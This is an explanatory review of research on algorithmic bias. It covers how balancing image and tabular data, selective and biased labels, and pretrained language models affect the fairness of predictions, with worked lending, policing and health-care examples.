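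They measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their average. If a dataset shows women with forks 100 times and with skis 20 times, the average is 60, the standard deviation is 40, and the coefficient is 0.67. Equal counts would give 0. Their program builds a dataset one picture at a time, always adding the picture that makes the counts most even.

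With the same type of network that Wang and colleagues used, amplification was 2.3 points, compared with 10.37 for the earlier balanced set, and precision was slightly higher, at 48.9. Amplification was also 44% to 64% lower in three other types of network. These large improvements suggest that the original experiment's results understated how much changing the data can help. But amplification is the model's leakage minus the dataset's, so it also shrinks if the dataset leaks more. Agarwal and colleagues compare the differences without giving the two leakage figures behind them, so it isn't clear how much less the outputs reveal about sex.

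Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, studied combinations of traits that engineers miss when they balance one trait at a time. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each skew towards men, but unloading indoors skews towards women, because men tend to unload packages outdoors and women tend to unload laundry or dishes indoors.

To show that a model can pick up patterns in combinations of features, researchers split pictures of handwritten digits into two arbitrary groups and turned some of the corner pixels white. Each white corner was equally common in both groups, but one group made up 80% of the pictures in which two particular corners were white. In the trained network's predictions, that share rose to 92%. The usual measures, which check one corner at a time, showed no amplification.

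Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also tried data repair on real photographs, and measured how much the skew of each combination changed between the training data and the predictions. On COCO, data repair made the average change worse, raising it from 14.5 points to 17.2. On imSitu, it reduced the average change from 37.5 points to 16.2. They write of "the futility of balancing datasets", partly because there are too many combinations to balance. The imSitu result is hard to reconcile with that claim, since few of the other methods they tested improved the result nearly as much.

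Their measure also needs care because it counts a change in either direction as amplification. In a version of COCO that they had balanced one object at a time, the average change across single objects and combinations was 21.9 points regardless of direction, but −16.3 when they kept the plus and minus signs. So the predictions usually leaned less towards the over-represented sex than the training data had, which most people would not call amplification. The researchers count both directions because slightly more than half the people typing in imSitu are women, and a model that predicted fewer could reinforce a stereotype.

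### A billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested balancing at closer to commercial scale. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, each on a billion image-text pairs. They balanced perceived gender in the training data and removed its correlation with occupation.

The researchers measured representation skew by having each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, few of which show people. A model with no evidence of gender should favour neither word. They measured association skew by comparing how strongly each model linked the names of occupations to photographs of men and of women. Balancing reduced both kinds of skew. The models could still tell men from women about as well as before, so the reduction did not come simply from ignoring gender.

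The researchers also switched some models between original and balanced data partway through training. Representation skew depended heavily on whichever data came last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. A company that downloads a finished model can therefore fix its general preference for "man" over "woman" fairly easily by fine-tuning it, which means training it for a short further period on balanced data. Association skew changed gradually with the total time a model spent on balanced data, regardless of order, so to weaken a link between men and pilots, it is better to use balanced data from the start.

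The researchers tried to break the correlation between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases, in case these proxies indirectly linked gender to occupation. This reduced representation skew, especially in larger models, but left association skew worse than balancing only gender and occupation did. The researchers think this happened because no choice of examples could satisfy both the original requirements and the added ones.

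Balanced models tended to do better at classifying pictures and worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. This was because balancing had removed pictures of people, which hardly matter for classification tests like ImageNet but matter a good deal for retrieval tests like COCO, where more than 40% of the examples include people. When the researchers filtered out badly matched captions and used a newer design, SigLIP, balancing no longer made retrieval worse. COCO image-to-text retrieval rose from 86.0% to 87.1% with balancing, and ImageNet classification rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

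Balancing the data still left much of the skew in the SigLIP models. The researchers showed the models photographs of a randomly chosen man and woman and asked which had a given occupation, such as nurse. For the most skewed occupation in one set of photographs, the model went from choosing one sex about 69% of the time to about 65%, which narrowed the gap between the sexes from 38.8 percentage points to 29.9. On two other sets, the gap shrank by 12% and 28%. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in use, and they recommend combining it with changes to training and to the outputs.

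### Faces that were missing

Balancing the data improves a model more easily when the model does badly because its training data included too few members of a group. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) merged two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and filled gaps from other sources to create BalancedFace, which was meant to have equal shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained identical networks on each of the three collections to classify faces as male or female.

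The network trained on FairFace correctly classified 65.0% of Black women and 84.5% of East Asian women, the lowest and highest rates among women of the five racial groups reported. With BalancedFace, the rates were 72.1% and 81.0%, which narrowed the gap from 19.5 percentage points to 8.9. About two-thirds of the reduction came from better results for Black women and the rest from worse results for East Asian women. The rate for women in their sixties rose from 57.9% to 63.2%, but overall accuracy fell slightly.

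The size of these gains is uncertain. Bahiru and colleagues divided each collection into its own training and test pictures, so the three networks seem to have been tested on different pictures, and some of the improvement could come from easier faces. They are also inconsistent about their method. They describe ordinary training on all three datasets, which would isolate the effect of the data, but in their conclusion they credit adversarial training, a method like Wang's critic. The result fits the common-sense expectation that more examples of neglected groups help, but it needs to be replicated with a shared test set.

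### Records in tables

Data about borrowers or defendants usually come as a table, and everything the model can use is in a column that engineers can inspect. Photographs have no such columns, which probably helps explain why correcting data has worked better on tables than on images.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for reducing bias on three widely used sets of records, averaging the results over four types of model. One method, Correlation Tuning, adjusts the training data to weaken the correlation between a protected attribute and the outcome. The gap below is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups receive the favourable prediction.

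| Prediction and groups compared | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 18.1 | 13.3 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| High income, by race | 9.8 | 5.5 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| No reoffending, by sex | 28.4 | 6.0 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| No reoffending, by race | 28.7 | 8.0 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| No default, by sex | 2.1 | 0.9 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| No default, by age | 5.3 | 2.6 | 81.3 | 81.2 |

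These reductions are large, and accuracy barely fell. A method that changes the predictions after training narrowed the reoffending gap between the sexes further, to 4.0 points, but accuracy fell to 60.9%.

Still, an engineer who looks at only one gap can miss a problem. Another data-correction method, LTDD, also reduced the income gap by sex to 13.3 points. But the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly identified grew from 9.6 points to 12.0.

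It also matters which data engineers balance, because balancing the test data can make a system look fairer than it would be in use. Several earlier studies had tested language models on such predictions using equal numbers of each group and each outcome. When Li and colleagues repeated such tests on income records in their natural proportions, the gap in favourable predictions was on average 138% larger.

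In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue that many methods remove more from the data than they need to. They start from an inequality:

ρ(u(X), A) ≤ ρ(X, A)

Here X is the data about a person, A is the person's group, and u(X) is any prediction computed from the data. The symbol ρ is the strongest correlation obtainable between two things by transforming them in any way, and it is zero only if they are independent. So if the data are independent of a person's group, the predictions will be too. But the predictions can be independent of group even when the data are not. For example, a lender's records might include shoe size, which differs between men and women but has no bearing on repayment. The lender can make predictions that are independent of sex without removing that difference from the data.

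Their method therefore alters the data for a particular prediction task. One neural network changes the records slightly while another learns to predict from them, and the first receives a penalty whenever the predictions depend on group membership or become less accurate. In tests on income, employment and health insurance records, this generally gave a slightly better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than four other ways of correcting data. Methods that build fairness into the training of the final model did slightly better still.

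Correcting the data is attractive because a company can do it once, before sharing a dataset with users who may know or care little about fairness. However, Sohn and colleagues assume that users will apply the same changes to the records of new people, and those changes depend on each person's group. A lender using the method would therefore need to know every applicant's race or sex, and could not just download the corrected data and train a model in the usual way.

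### When to expect balancing to work

Balancing the training data is most likely to work when a group has too few examples, its labels are accurate, and the few characteristics that set it apart are all recorded. Suppose a bank has records of 50,000 borrowers from cities and 500 from farming villages. Its model rejects many farmers because their income is irregular, although most farmers with irregular incomes repay. Another 5,000 village records would probably fix this, because the bank has recorded correctly who repaid and the data already include the timing of income, which is the main thing that sets the farmers apart.

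The last condition would fail if the data were photographs of farmers instead of a table, because nobody could list everything in the pictures that correlates with being a farmer. The extra records would not help if loan officers had marked late payers from the villages as defaulters but given city borrowers more time, for the same reason as in the hiring example.

Accurate labels are also a reason to be cautious about removing association skew. The bank reweighted its records so that men and women had the same repayment rate of 85%. If it knew nothing else about them, it would expect 150 defaults among 1,000 men. But if the original records were accurate and future borrowers are like past ones, 200 will default.

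## How selection and labels decide whether a model inherits bias

The forecast of 200 defaults could be wrong if prejudiced loan officers turned good applicants away or marked late payers as defaulters. Whether a model trained on such records repeats the prejudice depends on how the prejudice affected the records and on what the model learns to predict. Sometimes the model favours the group that the officers treated badly, although many people expect "bias in, bias out".

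### When prejudice makes a group look better

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) uses a mathematical model of police searches to show how this can happen. The records show whether a pedestrian had contraband only if an officer searched that person. Such data have selective labels, meaning the outcome is known only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. A bank's repayment records have the same gap. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers are prejudiced against Black pedestrians and that they notice things the records omit, such as a pedestrian's behavior.

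An officer searches a pedestrian when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Here Y is 1 if the person has contraband and 0 if not, so the left side is the chance that a search finds contraband. X is what the records contain, U is what only the officer sees, and R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The burden of a search is c, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and τ is the strength of the prejudice. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the officer searches white pedestrians whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 30% and Black pedestrians whose chance is at least 20%.

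A data scientist then uses the completed searches to train an algorithm that predicts Y from X and R. According to Theorem 1, as τ rises, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians with any given recorded features falls or stays the same, while the predictions for white pedestrians do not change. An automated search rule based on these predictions would therefore pick out fewer Black pedestrians if the officers had been more prejudiced, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

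The proof starts with pedestrians of one race who have identical records. The officer estimates each person's risk as the average for people with that record, adjusted up or down for what only the officer can see, and searches everyone whose adjustment is above some threshold. The algorithm's data omits these adjustments, so it learns the average risk plus the mean adjustment among the people searched, which makes its predictions too high. A more prejudiced officer lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians and leaves the one for white pedestrians unchanged. The additional Black pedestrians searched have smaller adjustments than anyone already searched, so the mean adjustment cannot rise. If the officer searches every Black pedestrian, the adjustments cancel out and the algorithm learns the true rate.

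### A prejudiced loan officer

Prejudiced police create more records of the people they dislike, while prejudiced loan officers create fewer. Rambachan and Roth show that bias reversal happens in both cases.

Suppose 100 applicants from one group have identical files. Fifty of them have a good sign that the bank does not record, such as a convincing explanation for a gap in employment, and 90% of them would repay. The other 50 lack it, and 60% of them would repay. The true repayment rate is therefore 75%.

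An officer who requires a 55% chance of repayment approves all 100, and 75% of the borrowers in the records repaid. A prejudiced officer who requires 80% from this group approves only the 50 with the good sign, and 90% of the borrowers in the records repaid. The next table gives the score each of three models would assign to a new applicant with the same file.

| What the model learns to predict | After the officer with the 55% cut-off | After the prejudiced officer |
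|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using approved applicants only | 75% | 90% |
| The officer's approval | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting rejected applicants as defaulters | 75% | 45% |

If a second group has the same mix of applicants but faced the 55% cut-off, a model trained on repayment will give its members a 75% chance of repaying. The group that suffered the prejudice then has an advantage of 15 percentage points, but only because the model overestimates its repayment rate. A bank that trusted the model and approved all 100 applicants from that group would expect ten defaults and get 25. Of the 50 people the officer had refused, 30 would repay their loans and 20 would default, which could damage their credit for years. Rambachan and Roth likewise distinguish between favouring a group and being accurate about it, because as the prejudice grows, the predictions favour the group more and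 become less accurate.

The other two models inherit the prejudice, in line with the usual saying. Rambachan and Roth prove this in general for models that copy past decisions (Theorem 2) and for models that treat every missing outcome as a zero (Theorem 3). In both cases the prejudice changes the label, whereas in the first model it changes only who is in the data.

Developers of hiring software often train it on past hiring decisions, and medical researchers often record patients as healthy if nobody tested them. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model trained on those records may recommend fewer tests for women, which would perpetuate the gap in testing. Their method replaces the assumed "healthy" label with an estimated probability of illness, and accounts for how likely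 each patient was to be tested. In simulations, and in a sepsis task that combined real patient records with simulated testing decisions, this narrowed the difference in performance between groups without making the model worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. However, the method assumes that the records contain everything relevant to illness that doctors used in choosing whom to test. That assumption fails in the loan example, because the officer saw a sign that the bank did not record.

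### How far bias reversal goes

Theorem 1 depends on accurate labels. If police plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones, the algorithm will learn from false outcomes. Rambachan and Roth model only one kind of discrimination, in which the decision-maker judges everyone's risk correctly but holds one group to a stricter standard. They warn that the effects could differ if the decision-maker relies on stereotypes or judges one group less precisely.

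In a variation of the loan example, an unprejudiced officer requires a 70% chance of repayment from everyone, but can recognise the good sign only in applicants from the officer's own community. From that community, the officer approves the 50 people with the sign, and 90% repay. Applicants from elsewhere all appear to have a 75% chance of repaying, so the officer approves all 100, and 75% repay. A model trained on repayment will favour the officer's community, although both groups are equally creditworthy and the officer approved more people from the other one.

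Bias reversal also requires that the model's inputs distinguish the groups. If the law forbids using race as an input, bias reversal still occurs when the other features reveal race completely. When they reveal it only partly, the effect can be in either direction, because the good outcomes of people who met the higher standard may also raise the scores of members of the other group with similar records.

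Rambachan and Roth tested their theorems on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used only searches of Black and white pedestrians, so they knew whether each person had contraband. They used half of these records to estimate each person's risk from everything in the file, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. To imitate police forces with different degrees of prejudice, they treated lower-risk people in the other half as if they had not been searched, using a different cut-off for each race. They then trained new models that could not see the stated reason.

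The results matched the theory. As the simulated police became more prejudiced, the model that predicted contraband among the people searched ranked fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. The models that predicted searches, or that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, ranked more of them there.

The simulation shows that the effect can be large enough to matter with real features and limited data. It cannot show what a model trained on the original records would do, because the researchers invented the prejudice and began with people real officers had already chosen to search. They also kept the total number of searches fixed, so additional searches of Black pedestrians meant fewer and more selective searches of white pedestrians. That would raise the predicted risk for white pedestrians and probably explains part of the change.

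Evidence from real lending is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found that an online lender's model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's, but did not trace either error to past prejudice.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Label bias occurs when recorded labels differ systematically from what they are meant to measure, and differ more for some groups than for others. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, divide it into three kinds. The label may record something other than what matters, such as salary instead of skill. It may record the right thing with an instrument that works less well for some people, such as a pulse oximeter on dark skin. Or it may be the opinion of a prejudiced person. They point out that nobody can find label bias by looking at the data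 alone, because whether a label is biased depends on what the model is supposed to predict, and salaries are accurate labels for a model that predicts salaries.

The best-known case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that selects patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

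Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software did not use race, but its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice.

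Checking the predictions against the recorded costs would not have revealed the problem. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were therefore close to calibrated for cost: people with the same score had about the same costs, whatever their race. Looking for a skew against Black patients would not have helped either. They made up about 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, and their average costs were higher than white patients' because they were sicker. Removing that association between race and cost would probably have made things worse.

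Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. These widely quoted figures describe a hypothetical ranking based on patients' actual illnesses, data that no software can have in advance.

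They also trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. The table shows the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of patients selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
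| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it identified. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the sample and the features but trained the model to predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

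Having far more patients had not removed the bias. More records of Black patients would have helped the software predict their costs more precisely, but cost was the wrong target. Human review also did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. This supports both aims in part. The researchers found the problem by looking at how ill people were, as those who put outcomes first recommend, but they fixed it by changing the training data.

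### More features and more records

Engineers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore any that don't help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that this can backfire when the label is biased. Their main example is software that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its makers train it on arrests because nobody has complete records of crimes.

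Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 people each. In both, 50 people commit a crime every year and the others never do. Each year, police arrest 80% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. A model has to assess the people police did not arrest last year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest last year | 60 | 90 |
| Offenders among them | 10 (17%) | 40 (44%) |
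| People police will arrest this year | 8 (13%) | 8 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch most offenders. People with clean records in the heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore less likely to commit a crime than those with clean records in the other neighbourhood, but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses people's neighbourhood will predict arrests better, but it will score the first group as riskier even though they are less likely to commit a crime. Without that information, it would give everyone with a clean record the same score, which is less harmful.

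The general rule is to leave out a feature if, among people alike in every other recorded way, it goes up with the label and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. An engineer can check the feature's relationship to the label from the data, but checking its relationship to the true outcome usually requires an assumption about that outcome. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the rule on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, they had to simulate who reoffended. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history, but hurt if they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to.

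Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a better check in health care, because Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of their data that included measures of illness. Zanger-Tishler's team trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

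Deleting features is not generally wise. If a label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, more features are still better. When the label is accurate, leaving out sex can hurt women, as it does in risk scores for violent crime.

Collecting more records can also make matters worse. Li and colleagues (not the group that compared bias-reduction methods on tabular data) used US census records showing whether people earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. The researchers treated income as a biased measure of what people deserved to earn, and created a "true" label by changing some women's answers from no to yes until the two rates matched. They then had a program choose up to 200 people and learn from their recorded labels, aiming to improve both accuracy and fairness.

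As the program collected more data, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the "true" labels. The recorded labels also made the model appear to serve women better than men, when it served women worse. This happens because a model that answers "no" for every woman matches about 90% of their recorded labels but only about two-thirds of their "true" ones. A program that seeks more data for whichever group has the lower recorded accuracy would therefore help the men.

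The researchers found a similar pattern with 1,471 Twitter posts that people had checked for offensive language. To represent a worst case, they took each post's label from the annotator with the largest racial disparity in accuracy. These experiments therefore show that more data can increase a bias while appearing to reduce it, but not how often this happens.

### Recovering an accurate model from biased records

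If the labels are biased and nobody can replace them, a requirement on the model's outputs may help. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied Equal Opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of the people recorded as qualified in each group. They prove that with some kinds of biased data, this rule leads to the most accurate model possible, although engineers usually expect such rules to reduce accuracy.

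In an example adapted from theirs, a company is hiring from a large group of 240 people and a small group of 80. A quarter of each group is qualified, and a good test would identify them perfectly. The records for the large group are accurate and show 60 qualified people. In the small group, 48 of the 60 unqualified people never applied, and a prejudiced manager marked 12 of the 20 qualified people as unqualified, choosing them without regard to their test results. The records therefore cover 32 people from the small group, eight of whom appear qualified.

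Eight out of 32 is a quarter, the same rate as in the large group, so the data has no association skew between group and label. Reweighting the records to equalise the two rates would change nothing. Yet a model trained to make as few mistakes as possible will reject everyone in the small group, because according to the records that makes eight mistakes, whereas accepting the 20 qualified people makes 12.

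Equal Opportunity prevents this. Under the rule, a model that rejects all eight apparently qualified people in the small group must also reject all 60 in the large one, which makes 68 recorded mistakes. A model that accepts everyone who is truly qualified satisfies the rule, because it accepts all the apparently qualified people in both groups. It makes only 12 recorded mistakes, so the correct model is now the one with the fewest.

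The theorem also covers cases in which the best model is imperfect. For example, it holds for any degree of these biases if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Requiring the model instead to accept an equal share of each group overall does not recover the best model. Reweighting works if the records only omit qualified people or only mislabel them, but it can fail when they do both.

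The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The two groups must be equally qualified, the best model must make errors equally often in both, and qualified people must be mislabelled at random. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. A company with biased records cannot easily check these assumptions, since the records that would show whether the groups are equally qualified are the ones it doubts. The experiments by Li and colleagues did not meet some of these conditions. Their program used fairness as a criterion for choosing a small number of records but did not have to satisfy a strict rule, and the women whose labels they changed were a random sample of lower earners, not of highly qualified women. The theorem therefore gives even someone who cares only about accuracy a good reason to consider outcome constraints, but it does not show that they work on biased labels in general.

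### Which way to correct

The same figures can therefore call for different corrections. In the bank's 2,000 records, 90% of the women and 80% of the men repaid, and reweighting made both rates 85%. At least three histories could have produced the original gap:

- The bank approved everyone who applied and recorded repayments accurately. Women really are better risks, and reweighting hides this.
- The bank approved every man but held women to a higher standard, and all the women who applied would have repaid at 80%. The records flatter women. Reweighting correctly removes the gap but leaves the bank expecting 150 defaults per 1,000 loans when it will get 200.
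- Officers marked late-paying men as defaulters but gave women more time, and with equal treatment both groups would have shown 90%. The records understate men's reliability. Reweighting again removes the gap, but now the bank expects 150 defaults and will get 100.

In the second history, someone who knew that the bank had discriminated against women might raise women's scores to compensate, which would increase the error. The bank can't tell from the 2,000 records which history is true. To find out, it needs to know who applied, whom it refused, what the officers saw but did not write down, and whether they defined default the same way for everyone.

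A lender may be able to collect some of the missing data by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults. When the label is in doubt, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a subset of people, even if the subset is too small to train a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify cost as the biased label in Obermeyer's health data using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the records. But the tool compared cost with measures of illness, which someone had to record first.

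People who focus on preventing harmful outcomes also need this information, because an auditor who compares default rates using the bank's own records will count the late-paying men as defaulters, just as the model did.

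## Whether bias in a pretrained language model reaches the task it is used for

The bank in these examples trains a model on its own records for one purpose, whereas most language software is built in two stages. A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous collection of text, usually by having it predict words. Other companies then adapt the model to thousands of tasks, such as sorting job applications or flagging abusive comments. They can fine-tune it on examples of the task, which changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or prompt it, which means giving it written instructions without changing the weights.

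The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour in the tasks it is later used for. If this is true, removing the stereotypes once would help everyone who uses the model, but otherwise much of that work would be wasted. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) made an early case for correcting the pretrained model first in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They argued that correcting each task separately can mean collecting more data, labelling protected attributes and reconsidering the fairness measure every time.

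### Measuring bias inside the model and in the task

Intrinsic bias is bias measured inside a pretrained model, and extrinsic bias is bias measured in the task for which someone uses it.

A common intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. For a word w, a set A of male words and a set B of female words, the test computes

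s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings are very similar. Suppose "physician" has a similarity of 0.5 with "he" and 0.3 with "she", while "secretary" has a similarity of 0.3 with "he" and 0.5 with "she". Then s is 0.2 for "physician" and −0.2 for "secretary", and the difference between these scores, 0.4, measures the stereotype. Researchers use longer lists of words and rescale the result.

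Researchers can measure extrinsic bias with WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. One sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and its counterpart has "she" instead of "he". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. If the software gets 90% of the stereotypical sentences right and 70% of the others, its extrinsic bias is 20 percentage points.

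### Early studies found little carry-over

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the first kind of measure predicts the second. They made more and less stereotyped versions of two types of embeddings, word2vec and fastText, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then built software on each version to resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

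Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores did not correlate reliably with bias in the task. The correlation was moderate for word2vec in the pronoun task, but most other conditions showed no correlation or a negative one. The direction of the bias could also depend on the type of embedding. Before any alterations, English hate-speech detectors built on fastText had precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) 10 points higher for posts aimed at men than for posts aimed at women, while for detectors built on word2vec it was 4 points lower.

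In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model. They fine-tuned it for two tasks, identifying a person's occupation from an online biography and recognising toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's word representations, removed gender stereotypes from them, or replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

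In the occupation task, these changes had little effect on the final bias. The model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", no matter how strongly the researchers had debiased it. A version with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

RoBERTa's intrinsic and extrinsic biases correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across terms for identity groups, such as "gay". But the fine-tuning data explained most of the correlation, probably because the biographies and comments in it contain many of the same stereotypes as the pretraining text.

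Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the fine-tuning data by equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the gaps hardly changed. As with the earlier photographs of men and women, proxies may be the reason, since a biography can reveal someone's sex through words such as "mother". In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) ran similar experiments on another model, BERT. Balancing the biographies did not help there either, but deleting 75 words closely associated with "he" or "she" reduced the bias in every occupation.

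Pretraining mattered more in the toxicity task. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity group from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's pattern of bias against those groups stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. In a model without pretraining, the old pattern disappeared, with a correlation of 0.09. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult, and that nothing in the fine-tuning data changed this association. This is good evidence that bias can carry over when the fine-tuning data do not cover the subject.

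### Did the two measures test the same thing?

An intrinsic measure may also fail to predict bias in a task because it measures a different stereotype. The WEAT word lists in the 2020 study tested associations of men and women with career and family, maths and arts, or science and arts. WinoBias tests stereotypes about particular jobs, and a model could have one kind of stereotype without the other.

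Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures of bias across 19 pretrained models. They too found mostly weak correlations, but some rose when they made the measures more alike. For example, one intrinsic measure tested how closely a model associated groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. For gender, its correlation with bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 when they used toxic and non-toxic words instead. Many of the other correlations remained statistically insignificant.

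Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English part of the 2020 study with word lists drawn from the tasks themselves. WEAT scores from these lists correlated with bias on WinoBias at 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists. For hate speech detection, the matched lists gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that word lists are harder to match to this task because a post can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

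The original study therefore seems to have understated the connection, at least for pronouns. But the new result is only modestly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove bias from a general-purpose model. Katô and Miyao chose the words for both altering and measuring the embeddings to suit each task. Engineers who know which association a task depends on can change it and expect results on the task to change too, but the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know every task it will be used for. And even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, on a scale from 0 to 1.

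### Prompted models keep the same stereotypes

People now often adapt language models by prompting, which the early studies did not test. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested it on two sizes of Llama 3 and on Falcon and Mistral models. They used the same measure of bias before and after prompting to avoid the mismatch between measures in earlier work.

The researchers showed each model sentences from WinoBias, which together mention 40 occupations. Before prompting, the model only continued a piece of text. Afterwards, it answered a multiple-choice question about who the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often the model chose it for male and for female pronouns. If a model chose "carpenter" for 80% of the male pronouns and 30% of the female ones, its bias for that occupation would be 50 points towards men.

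In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person. The table gives the average size of the bias in points, ignoring its direction. The prompts included three worked examples.

| Model | Ambiguous sentences, before prompting | Ambiguous, after | Clear sentences, before prompting | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
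| Falcon 40B | 39.7 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.7 | 45.5 | 22.4 | 12.8 |

Prompting reduced the bias on sentences that had a right answer. On sentences without one, only the largest model improved much, and the others relied on stereotypes roughly as much as before.

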